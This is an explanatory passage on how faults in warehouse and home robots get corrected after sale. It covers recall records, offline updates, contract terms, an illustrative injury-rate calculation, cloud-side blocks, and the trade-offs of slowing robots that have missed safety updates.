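American vehicle recalls also produce a public record. Waymo's recall filings give the number of cars affected and the dates of incidents, and describe the remedy. No equivalent register covers American warehouse robots, so if a policy update made a humanoid fall more often, customers at other sites might learn of it only from the manufacturer.

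If a warehouse keeps its robots on an isolated network for security, the manufacturer can't send them an urgent update remotely, so someone has to bring it in and check its signature. The purchase contract should name a person at each site who can restrict the robots at any hour. It should also require the site to confirm which software version every robot is running, because robots that were switched off or in a repair shop may have missed an update that the manufacturer sent.

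Home robots are harder to correct because many owners never register them or open the app again after setup. Suppose 10,000 home robots each work two hours a day and a fault injures someone once in 200,000 hours (all invented numbers). The fault will then cause one injury every ten days. If 90% of the robots install a correction, there will be one every 100 days. If half of the remaining owners then update after receiving messages, there will still be almost two injuries a year.

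A correction in the manufacturer's cloud service, like the one for Shark's vacuum cleaners, reaches every robot that depends on the service. It can't repair a fault in the software that moves the robot's limbs, but the service could block the affected task until the owner updates the robot. To reach owners of other robots, the company can use the app, the seller's customer records and a spoken warning from the robot. EU rules require companies to contact affected consumers directly when they have the contact details.

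Manufacturers could also design a robot to slow down or disable risky functions if it hasn't checked for safety updates in, say, 30 days. This would protect people in homes where nobody reads recall notices, but it would give the manufacturer more control over a robot the owner has paid for. It could also disable robots that have no fault if the company went bankrupt and shut down its servers. Slowing the robot is safer than switching it off, especially if a disabled person relies on it.

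None of this helps with a robot that has never been online and has no such time limit. Its manufacturer would have to find the owner through the shop that sold it or through public notices, and offer a refund, a replacement or a home visit. A refund may work better than another warning, because it gives an owner who has noticed nothing wrong a reason to reply.
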